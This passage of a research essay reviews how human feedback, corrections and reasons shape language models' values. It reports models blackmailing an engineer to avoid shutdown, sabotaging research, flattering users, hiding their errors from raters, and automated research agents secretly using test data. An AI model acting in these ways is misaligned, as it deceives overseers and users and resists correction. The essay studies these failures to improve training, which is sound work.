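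Recent experiments with language models support correcting their attempts. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a weaker model started to fix a software bug, and a stronger model took over at a random point. In one case, the weaker model spent 29 turns looking for the bug before the stronger one found and fixed it. The weaker model then trained only on the stronger model's part of each attempt, and only when the attempt passed the software's tests. Compared with imitating complete demonstrations, this raised the share of problems solved by 14 percent for a model with 7 billion weights and by 13 percent for one with 32 billion.

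However, the models need good material to practice on. Lauffer and colleagues found that training a model on its own unaided attempts could make it much worse, even when they kept only the successful ones. Some of those attempts included long loops of rereading the same files, and training reinforced the habit.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, either the student model or a stronger teacher model was chosen at random to act, and the teacher was chosen less often as training went on. Whichever model acted, the student was trained on what the teacher would have done. A student with 4 billion weights solved 27.3 percent of a standard set of software problems, and one with 8 billion solved 29.8 percent. These results were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than those of the best rival method.

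In the rival method, the teacher also marked the student's own attempts but never intervened during them. The extra gain probably came from the teacher's early help, which kept weak attempts from failing before there was anything useful to correct. Human tutors do much the same when they work through a first problem aloud and then gradually let the student take over.

No person taught these models, so the results support human correction only by inference. The weak point in that inference is that a person can't label every turn of every attempt quickly and consistently, as a strong model can. Still, the work would take less labor than it might seem. Li and colleagues trained on 2,338 tasks, and according to Lauffer and colleagues an attempt at such a task can take up to 80 turns. Even if every attempt took 80 turns, people spending a minute on each turn could correct one attempt at every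 task in about 3,100 hours, a tiny fraction of the human labor developers already buy.

### Marking answers or marking steps

A person who corrects a model has to choose between marking only the final result (outcome feedback) and marking each step (process feedback). Process feedback helps pupils up to a point. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that under outcome feedback, the only evidence about whether a step was valid is its effect on the final result.

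*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison, on grade-school mathematics. A model that learned only from correct final answers got 23.5 percent of the problems wrong, and one that imitated full human solutions got 22.3 percent wrong. Their reasoning differed much more. Among problems with correct final answers, 19.8 percent of the outcome-trained model's solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4 percent for the other model. One such solution was to a problem about how many masks a character uses in two days at six a day. It included the claim that there are two days in a day, but still reached the right answer, 12, by multiplying six by two.

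These percentages are rough, since the figure for the outcome-trained model ranged from 7.9 to 31.7 percent depending on whether one or both human markers had to call a step wrong. Uesato and colleagues also found that much of the gap disappeared when they trained the learner against a reward model instead of directly on the answers. The reward model was trained to predict only whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its predictions agreed more with human marks on the steps (85 percent) than with the marks on the answers it had trained on (77 percent). Apparently it was easier for the reward model to detect a bad step than to work out the answer. Training against it cut the share of flawed solutions from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

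Step marking did better on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A reward model trained on these marks then chose among many attempts at each new problem, and chose a correct one 78.2 percent of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, a reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 72.9 percent of the questions, compared with 63.8 percent for one trained on answers. Because the two reward models had seen different training data, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data, using the large reward model in place of human markers. Marking steps gave better results at every amount of data they tried.

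The same experiments showed that choosing which solutions to mark makes better use of markers' time. Marking an obviously wrong solution teaches the model little, so Lightman and colleagues mostly selected wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly. In the small-scale tests, this made each mark about 2.6 times as useful as marking solutions at random. On that estimate, 1,000 hours of marking selected solutions would teach the model as much as 2,600 hours of marking random ones.

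Models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero later learned difficult mathematics without any marks on their steps, and theory now partly explains this. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that outcome feedback is not fundamentally harder to learn from than process feedback, provided the training data covers the actions a good learner would take. Under its main bound, keeping the error constant in a task ten times as long could take up to 1,000 times as many examples, but the number doesn't grow exponentially with task length, as many researchers had feared it would.

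The result depends on how Jia and colleagues define the outcome, which is the sum of the true values of all the steps, so a bad step must lower the total. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this condition explicit. Training on outcomes alone pushes the model to keep track of its steps when a task's outcome depends closely on whether each step is correct. If that dependence is weak, the model may learn to get good outcomes without learning to take good steps.

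Outcome feedback can also fail in other settings. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested small models that reason in internal states instead of words. Outcome feedback alone did not reliably produce useful reasoning, but supervising the steps directly helped a great deal.

When a model is being taught values, a bad step can improve the measured outcome. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that their results might not carry over from mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other domains, a model might manipulate users who then report being more satisfied, and training on satisfaction would teach it to manipulate. A person who judged each message on its own merits could mark the manipulative one down whatever the user said later. Uesato and colleagues add that a model trained this way has less incentive to influence its future ratings,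 because those ratings don't count toward the reward for its current action. This is the best argument in the research on steps and outcomes for spending more human time on values.

Step feedback has its own problems, though. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that it can make training unstable and encourage needlessly long reasoning. The marker also has to recognize a good step. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared a program that checked each claim against the facts with a language model that judged the reasoning. The model trained by the language-model judge often wrote as if thinking aloud, and the judge may have rewarded the appearance of careful thought more than its accuracy. A human marker could make the same mistake, probably more often with moral reasoning than with arithmetic.

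### One token at a time

onPanda, a tool released in 2026 by researchers at the Chinese AI company StepFun and Xiamen University, comes closest to a tutor sitting beside a pupil. A person reads a model's answer and stops at the first wrong token. The tool shows the model's 20 most likely alternatives at that point, and the person clicks one or types something else. The tool then deletes the rest of the answer, and the model continues from the correction. The person repeats this at the next mistake until the answer is good enough.

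Most of the finished answer is still the model's own work. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in everyday use at the company, the model produced 97.0 percent of the tokens in accepted answers, people picked 2.1 percent from the list, and they typed 0.9 percent. By contrast, a person who rewrites a whole answer also changes a lot of wording that had nothing wrong with it, and training on the rewrite would push the model to copy all of those changes.

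A correction also carries much more information than a rating. A teacher who corrects one token in a 200-token answer, choosing from 20 possible replacements, can convey up to about 12 bits, compared with one bit for Turing's yes or no.

Yang and colleagues compared the tool with two common methods. Three annotators described 21 images, using each method on a third of the images in rotation:

| Method | Median time per answer | Mean time per answer | Usable answers | Change in how surprising the model finds the text |
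|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking four answers | 336 seconds | 684 seconds | 11 of 21 | −0.8% |
| Rewriting one answer | 681 seconds | 711 seconds | 21 of 21 | +36.3% |
| Correcting tokens with onPanda | 330 seconds | 516 seconds | 21 of 21 | +0.9% |

By median time, correcting tokens took about half as long as rewriting, and it kept the text close to what the model would have written itself. Part of the time saved comes from errors that would otherwise recur throughout an answer. Once someone corrects the first occurrence, the model tends to stay consistent with the correction. Quality was similar, with human judges preferring the onPanda answer to the rewritten one in 54.8 percent of pairs. These figures come from three annotators and 21 images, so they are only a first indication.

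StepFun's annotators have spent about 23,000 hours with the tool and made roughly 388,000 corrections, about one every three and a half minutes. They have worked mostly on images and audio. Sessions in which the model used software tools were rarer and took a median of 31 minutes.

Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether models learn more from these corrections than from ratings or rewritten answers. The data also loses some of its advantage as training changes the model, because the corrections then apply to mistakes the model used to make. The method works best when errors are rare, because if nearly every sentence needs fixing, the person might as well rewrite the answer.

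People also disagree about where the first error is. Four people independently corrected the same descriptions of pictures, which anyone can check by looking at the picture. Any two of them chose the same token 31 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent expected by chance, and came within four tokens of each other 44 percent of the time. When two people chose the same token, they agreed on the replacement 69 percent of the time.

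### What value learning lacks

In nearly all of this work, either the teacher knew the right answer, such as the limit on gifts or the value of *w\**, or the software came with tests. Nobody can specify good values in that way. DAgger requires less of the teacher than machine teaching does, because the expert only has to know the right action in each situation the learner reaches. People can often recognize a better action without being able to state the rule behind it, so correcting a model's own attempts seems a more realistic way to teach values than searching for the ideal set of examples. But the learner may reach situations that no person has faced. If a model doing a company's accounts finds signs of fraud by the manager who gave it the task, sensible people will disagree about whom it should tell, and a correction then passes on one person's opinion.

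Developers can see a model's weights but can't reliably tell from them whether the model is honest, so in practice they are like Liu's teachers who saw only outputs. Those teachers did fairly well because their learners were simple and gave the same answer to the same example whether or not anyone was teaching. A language model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each. A teacher would then choose lessons based on how the model behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves with users.

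Errors in values are also hard to check. Whether a kart has fallen off the track doesn't depend on the expert's opinion, but whether an answer is manipulative often depends on someone's judgment, and the people judging the model may be the same people who taught it. If they share a blind spot, the model will learn it and still pass their test.

Developers can get around this in narrow cases by setting up the facts themselves. For example, they could plant a mistake in a model's earlier work and see whether the model reports it when asked for a summary. A teacher would then know what the summary should include and could easily check it, so they could correct the model's attempts much as the human expert corrected the kart. None of the theorems here establish whether learning to report planted mistakes generalizes to reporting real ones.

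## Does more human feedback give models better values?

Several experiments from 2026 compared models given different amounts of feedback, or feedback from different sources. The ones that varied the amount of human feedback measured helpfulness, the quality of summaries or the soundness of floor plans. The ones that came closer to measuring values, for example by checking whether a model resorts to blackmail, mostly used training data written by other models. So no one has yet measured how a model's honesty changes with the hours people spend teaching it. The experiments do show how quickly extra feedback stops helping and which kinds of feedback help most.

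### What a fixed budget buys

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human and synthetic preference data at equal budgets. Each item is a pair of answers to one request, with the better answer labeled. A human-labeled pair costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. A small language model can write a conversation with two possible replies, and a larger one can choose between them, for about one cent. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models on each kind of data with budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also tried $13,000 of human data. Another model then judged how often each trained model's answer beat a reference answer.

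Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, after which it leveled off. The same money paid for between 76 and 769 human-labeled pairs, which hardly made the models more helpful. With 10,000 human-labeled pairs, which cost $13,000, two of the three models became more helpful than synthetic data had made them at any budget. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Splitting the $13,000 between the two kinds of data generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

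Human feedback looks better when compared by number of pairs instead of price. A hundred dollars buys nearly 10,000 synthetic pairs and $1,000 buys nearly 100,000, so in two of the three models, 10,000 human pairs improved helpfulness more than nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. But a single small model generated all the synthetic conversations, and a better model might have raised the limit. The judge was also a model, and it may share some preferences with the model that labeled the synthetic pairs.

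A small amount of human feedback can make a model worse. One of the three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, could already summarize fairly well, and its results with human data fell before they rose:

| Human-labeled pairs | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 76 | 33% |
| 230 | 20% |
| 769 | 28% |
| 3,000 | 31% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suspect that a small set of examples disrupts an ability the model already has without providing enough data to improve it. The other two models had almost no such ability to disrupt. If values respond to training the way summarizing does, a small pilot of labor-intensive training in values could fail even though a larger version would work.

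The source of the human judgments also mattered. Training on pairs of chatbot answers compared by instructed annotators improved the models steadily as the budget grew. Training on pairs of Reddit comments ranked by score left all three models less helpful than they were with no training. Reddit votes provide an enormous amount of human feedback, but people vote for jokes and for comments that happen to be near the top of the page.

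Expert feedback on a harder task shows a similar slowdown. In *FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026), practicing architects rated, ranked and corrected a small model's floor plans for apartment buildings. The researchers retrained the model on the first 1,500 examples, the first 3,000, and so on up to 9,000, and counted how many of its plans passed automatic checks. More feedback helped, but the researchers conclude that each addition helped less as the collection grew. However, one of the two largest gains came with the last 1,500 examples, so they may have stopped collecting feedback too early to see the limit.

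The researchers also updated the model between rounds, so the architects were correcting better drafts by the end, and it is unclear how much of the progress came from the number of corrections. Progress leveled off sooner on simple artificial buildings than on the outlines of real ones. A test on familiar cases can therefore make it look as if feedback has stopped helping when it still helps on unfamiliar cases, which matter most for values.

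### Why the hundredth rater adds little

Some of the error in a rating is personal. The rater was tired, or misread a sentence. Other errors are common to all the raters, for example if everyone slightly overrates confident answers. Averaging removes the personal errors and leaves the shared ones. If the personal errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the shared error is *b*, and *n* people rate the same answer, then the root-mean-square error of their average, which is roughly its typical distance from the truth, is:

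error = √(σ²/*n* + *b*²)

With σ = 1, the error falls like this:

| Raters | Error with no shared bias | Error with a shared bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The first nine extra raters remove most of the error that averaging can remove. After a hundred, the only way to improve much is to reduce the bias. Halving it to 0.15 would cut the error of a hundred raters from 0.32 to 0.18, which is lower than any number of raters could reach with the original bias. A reward model does something like this averaging across similar answers, so extra labels should reduce its random error but not the bias its raters share.

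The formula assumes that each response has a true rating. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in mental health, where mistakes can be fatal. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health, after a 90-minute session in which they practiced with the rating scales and discussed their differences. Only 9 to 30 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses, depending on which quality they were rating, while the usual minimum for such ratings is 40 percent. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed about most.

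Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the responses 2 points out of 5 for how clearly they conveyed the limits of what an AI can offer. She or he gave the same score to 96 percent of the responses that a colleague rated 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to be providing therapy.

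Both standards are reasonable, but neither psychiatrist holds the average of the two. If raters were evenly split between giving 4 points and giving 2, adding more of them would bring the average closer to 3, which would still be a full point off whichever standard is right. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such splits are, but their disagreement does show that expertise and practice together don't guarantee agreement.

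Some ratings may not express an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have never thought about, and give a different answer when asked again. They found the same pattern in two collections of ratings of the kind developers use. One person rated the same exchange three times, in which a user said hello and the chatbot offered to help, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points. Another gave 100 points for harmfulness to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words. When people rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases.

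This inconsistency seems to skew ratings in one direction, so it wouldn't average out as random error would. The less consistent raters scored requests as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of requests. The remaining raters may not have been right, since a lenient rater isn't necessarily careless. The researchers also don't know whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would behave better.

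Developers can also get more out of the ratings they already have. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement among raters, and gave contested comparisons less influence on training. In one dataset, this raised the share of comparisons that counted as ties from 12 to 29 percent. With two of the three training methods, the models' win rates changed by about three percentage points or less, and occasionally fell. With the third, which had been unstable, win rates rose by as much as 20 points.

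Those results concern helpfulness, and the approach has a weakness when applied to values. Huang and colleagues assume that the ratings reflect one true preference, which they infer from agreement among raters. If most raters share a bias, the method will treat the few who don't as unreliable. It would probably have given less weight to the strict psychiatrist.

### Answers that raters like

Raters seem to share a bias toward answers that agree with the user. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. One of the best predictors of which answer people preferred was whether it matched the views the user had expressed. People usually, but not always, preferred a correct answer to a well-written one that repeated the user's mistake. Training on many such comparisons teaches a model to agree with users, a habit researchers call sycophancy.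 Tom Hosking and colleagues found in 2024 that people also noticed fewer factual errors in answers that sounded confident.

More feedback from users can make a model's values worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had probably weakened another signal that limited the flattery. An enormous number of people gave feedback, and nearly all of them were rating answers the model had given them.

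Raters can also approve wrong answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with human feedback on difficult reading questions and programming tasks, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training did not make the models more accurate, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. The models had learned to make their mistakes harder to spot, for instance by defending a wrong answer with selected evidence.

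Here labor-heavy shaping has an advantage over collecting more quick ratings. A rater with an hour could check the evidence, run the program, or ask a colleague, and so reduce an error that a thousand hurried raters would share. A developer can also choose raters whom the model isn't flattering. But extra time helps only with errors the rater could discover. It wouldn't have reconciled the psychiatrists' two standards unless a long discussion had persuaded one side.

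### When the score goes up and the answers get worse

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people rated. As training changes the language model, it starts to produce different kinds of answers, including some that the reward model overrates. Training then makes the overrated answers more common. This leads to what researchers call overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people care about levels off and eventually falls.

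Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it at OpenAI in 2022, using a large reward model to play the part of the human raters so that they could check true quality at any point. One of their tests simply picked the highest-scoring answer from many attempts. The harder one selects, the further the chosen answers move from what the model would normally write. If *d* measures that distance, the gain in true quality followed this curve:

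gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

The number α reflects how well the score tracks quality at the start, and β reflects how quickly it stops doing so. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 and falls to zero when *d* is 4. If more labels cut β in half, the gain would instead peak at 2 when *d* is 4.

Gao and colleagues found that more labels raised true quality and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models hardly did better than guessing. But extra labels only postpone the decline, and the labels in this experiment came from the same standard the researchers used to check the results. When people supply the labels, a better reward model reproduces the raters' preferences more exactly, including their preference for agreement. More labels would then let training go further toward what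 raters approve of, which could be further from honesty.

The floor-plan project shows how a learned score can go wrong. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues trained their model on a combination of automatic checks and a score from a reward model, which was based on the architects' rankings. When they capped the reward model's influence, the plans scored about 0.85 out of 1 for geometric correctness. Without the cap, the reward model's score climbed to about 29 and outweighed the checks, and geometric correctness averaged only 0.38, though this varied a lot between runs. The researchers could see the problem because a program can tell whether two rooms overlap, but if a model became less honest in the same way, the training might look like a success.

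### Fresh feedback, and comments instead of scores

Developers can stop training before the decline, collect feedback on what the model is doing now, update the reward model and resume training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how much expert time this would take, using a stronger model in place of a human expert. In one experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed them with detailed comments and a score out of 100.

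When the expert scored every story during training, the average score rose by 39 points, but this took about 100,000 reviews. Ye and Benton then let an ordinary copy of the small model do the scoring. The stories improved at first but began to get worse within a few hundred steps, after achieving only 8 percent of the possible gain. They then trained the copy on the expert's reviews and updated it with new reviews every few hundred steps. This achieved about 80 percent of the gain with as little as a twentieth of the reviews, and all of it with a third of them. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for AI safety research, and a tenth of the reviews was enough for the full gain.

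Ye and Benton also found that overoptimization is hard to undo, which is a reason to spread human attention throughout training instead of using it all before the model starts practicing. DAgger, which corrects a learner in the situations its own actions lead to, is based on the same idea.

The comments mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores stopped being a reliable guide for the stories within 200 steps of each update. One trained on the same number of full reviews stayed reliable much longer, with 800 steps between updates. In a smaller test, a reward model given the comments without the scores did as well as one given both. A whole-number score out of 100 carries less than seven bits of information, and the reward model can't determine from it whether a story lost points for its plot or its prose. These measurements support Turing's argument for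 giving the teacher a language channel.

Comments cost more than scores, though, because they take longer to write. After reading a story, a person might need ten minutes to write a useful comment but ten seconds to give a score. A developer might therefore get many more scored stories for the price of 3,000 commented ones. The experiment counted reviews, and nobody has compared the two methods at equal cost. Both experiments also measured skill, with one model as the judge. It is a guess that comments would help as much with honesty, but a reasonable one, since scores often leave out the reason for a moral judgment.

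Two other ways of saving the expert's time worked less well. A rubric that the expert model wrote from a handful of reviews achieved about a third of the gain on stories, and on research plans it did no better than the original grading instructions. This may not apply to the rubrics that AI companies buy, which people write for a single task and check carefully. Choosing the stories that the reward model was most uncertain about, instead of random ones, made no difference, although similar selection had helped in Lightman and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

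### Training on the reasons

The best recent evidence on how to teach a model values comes from Anthropic's work on teaching reasons. Earlier tests had put models in invented dilemmas. In one, an assistant learns it is about to be shut down and could prevent this by blackmailing an engineer. Models from several companies sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behavior out of Claude. The researchers measured how often a model chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. These tests measure conduct, so they come closer to measuring values than ratings of helpfulness do.

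The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation in similar dilemmas, but this lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. They then produced new examples in which the assistant also explained its decision in terms of its ethics and values. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 percent.

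Another set of examples, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, did equally well with about a thirtieth of the text. These conversations looked very different from the test, so the result is better evidence that the model had learned something general. The model trained on them also behaved best in a broader automated audit. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, the autistic children who learned to follow a therapist's hand had passed the test in the room where they were taught.

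Carefully revising each example mattered a great deal. To make the advice conversations, Claude drafted a reply, compared it with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misconduct rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent. So a small number of carefully revised examples beat a much larger number of ordinary ones, which is close to what supporters of labor-heavy shaping would predict. But while people wrote the constitution and designed the process, Claude did the labor of applying it thousands of times. The experiments don't show whether human writers would have done better or worse.

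Reasons can also determine which value a model learns from an example. Anthropic researchers first trained each model on documents that gave a different reason for preferring certain cheeses. They then trained all the models on identical examples of that preference, which did not themselves show which value was intended. The models went on to show different preferences in art and transportation, each in line with the reason given in its documents.

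According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, the documents had to explain that the behavior followed from the value, not just mention both. Documents that gave the values behind a set of rules also led to better behavior in new situations than the rules alone, which models tended to reinterpret in self-serving ways. Hoffman believed much the same about parents who explain their reasons. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a constitution might teach a model to recite it without following it.

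### Models as alignment researchers

A model that can write training examples may also be able to decide which training methods to try. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave that job to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and checked its scores on several tests, repeating this process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it damaged the model's general abilities.

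The best methods reduced all ten kinds of behavior. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, agents trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the model came close to the released version's scores on the same ten problems. Here too, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the number.

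For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven problems from the set. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

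Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas an agent could learn from each failure. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea improved the model without damaging its other abilities, which suggests that hardly anyone can get this right on the first try. A fairer test would let both sides revise their methods.

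People still made the search possible by choosing the ten problems and several different tests for each. The variety of tests was essential because agents with only one test to improve on found methods that didn't carry over to others. People also had to guard against cheating, since agents broke the rules in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using test data or by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

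Models do much worse when the only test is somebody's judgment. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept the 92 pairs where they felt strongly about their judgments. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

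With 92 pairs, chance could move the model's figure by about ten points in either direction, so the model may have been barely better than guessing, but it was probably worse than the humans. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model did little thinking. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the benchmark measures which proposals researchers liked, not which would have worked.

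Together with the success of the automated researchers, this suggests that human time is now hardest to replace where no good test exists yet, which is true of many aspects of a model's values. An agent can raise a model's score on an honesty test overnight, but deciding whether the test measures honesty is more like judging a research proposal.

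## Which parts of the human evidence fail to transfer to models?

Tutoring helps children for several reasons, and some of them depend on facts about children that aren't true of models. If a tutor's main achievement is to keep a restless nine-year-old working, trials of tutoring say little about a learner that never gets restless. VanLehn's four factors cover some of the reasons, and others come from the pupil's situation or from the relationship:

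| Why tutoring helps a child | Closest counterpart in a model | Does the benefit carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor keeps the pupil working | Having some successful attempts to learn from | Mostly not |
| The pupil escapes a class set at one pace | Escaping text in random order | Partly, but software can set the pace |
| The tutor saves the pupil's limited time | Saving computing time | Mostly not |
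| The pupil practices at the right stage | Tasks of suitable difficulty | Yes, though software can do much of this |
| The tutor catches errors | Corrections and ratings that change the weights | Yes, with side effects |
| The pupil feels attached to the tutor | None known | Probably not |

No trial has measured how much each of these contributes to the effect of tutoring, so nobody can subtract the ones that don't apply and estimate an effect size for models.

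### Attention, pace and time

A model doesn't need encouragement to keep going, because the training program updates its weights whether or not the text is interesting. A large part of what tutors do therefore doesn't transfer. When human tutors edited LearnLM's messages, for instance, they most often adjusted the pace, usually because the pupil had lost patience.

Training can still stall, for a different reason. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the program compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is:

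chance of no success = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has about a 53 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that chance rises to more than 99 percent.

A model may almost never do what people want to reward, which could be a serious problem for teaching values. If it admits its earlier mistakes once in 10,000 attempts, a reward for admitting them will hardly ever have any effect. A person can start the training by writing some good examples, which takes far less time than judging every attempt.

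Tutoring also frees pupils from the pace of a class, which is too fast for some and too slow for others. A model has no classmates, but its early training isn't tailored to it either. Aydin and colleagues point out that developers usually shuffle the pretraining text at random. Later in training, software can track how often the model succeeds at each kind of task and choose tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy. This doesn't require a person, and human tutors mostly follow a standard sequence anyway.

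The average tutoring effects of 0.37 and 0.42 SD come from comparing tutored pupils with pupils in ordinary schooling. A model in reinforcement learning already practices individually and gets feedback on its own attempts, so it is more like a pupil who has tutoring software. In VanLehn's comparisons, human tutors beat software that gave feedback on steps by only 0.21 SD. That figure is probably a better guide to what human teachers could add to a model's skills. It is less useful for values, because the software in those experiments could check the answers.

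A tutor who gets a pupil unstuck in one minute instead of twenty saves the pupil's time, which is scarce. A model can make millions of attempts, many of them at once, and a failed attempt wastes only computing power, so the scarce resource in training a model is the teacher's time.

If an AI learns fast enough, its human teachers could delay its training. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12: Two paths forward*, Steven Byrnes (revised 2026) considers a hypothetical AI that works like a human brain but runs 1,000 times as fast, so it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. If its training also required 5,000 hours of live conversation with people, that would take 30 weeks without a break, and a competitor who skipped the conversations would finish much sooner. Byrnes adds that copies of the AI could talk to different people at the same time and then combine what they had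 learned, perhaps with a small loss. With 500 copies, the conversations would take ten hours. Language models don't work like brains, but developers can already train them on many conversations at once, so the main obstacle is the cost of the people rather than the delay.

### Practice, correction and attachment

Matching practice to the learner's stage transfers fairly well to models. Even a model with a single weight overshoots if an example is too strong for its step size, and larger models did best with easy examples first and harder ones later. A developer can also measure a model's stage more precisely than a tutor can judge a pupil's, by running the model on the same task a hundred times and counting the successes.

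Feedback on errors is the part of tutoring with the closest counterpart in model training. A pupil can ignore or misunderstand a correction, while gradient descent changes a model's weights regardless. But it makes the change that most reduces the measured error, which may not be the change the teacher intended. A pupil who hears "don't flatter people" can ask whether that rules out praising good work, but a model can't ask what a correction means while its weights are being adjusted.

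The personal bond is the least likely to transfer to models, because nobody has shown that a model has anything like a child's attachment to a mentor, or like the sympathy and guilt in Hoffman's account of discipline. The loss may be small for academic lessons, since tutors who stayed with one student did no better than tutors who rotated, but the bond could account for much of the effect on values.

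### Does a learner need the right drives?

Some researchers think a good upbringing could work on a machine much as it does on a child, because experience matters more than how the learner is built. Scott Viteri defends this view for sufficiently capable AI in the essay *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, where "nurture" means the training data and procedure, and "nature" means the chips, the network design and gradient descent.

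Viteri claims that only a few kinds of mind work well. Image classifiers that are accurate enough tend to develop the same internal concepts, such as detectors for curves. Values are made out of concepts, so Viteri expects the need to work well to limit the range of values too. If octopuses had invented language models, they would first have needed computers, factories and a global economy, and Viteri thinks that cooperation on this scale would have given them reasonably human values. Viteri also cites the "bitter lesson", the idea that AI systems that learn from large amounts of computation beat systems with built-in knowledge. Viteri concludes that the job of researchers who want AI to have good values is "to be good parents".

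The step from cooperation to kindness is the weakest. Viteri admits that a civilization devoted to making paperclips could cooperate well internally, and leaves the reply to a later essay. Viteri also thinks an AI could become powerful enough to kill people before any such pressure had made it wise.

In the comments on the essay, Byrnes replied that a loving home shapes only a learner built to respond to it. A loving family could raise a rock, for example, and the rock would not change. Viteri objected that a rock is not an AI. Byrnes then described a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a board and plays against itself for ten years. The program is an AI and lives in the same home as a child would, but it learns only chess. Most children play with each other because they want to, and Byrnes attributes that desire to a drive in the brain. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes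 adds that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great affection, and that this has often ended in terrible injuries.

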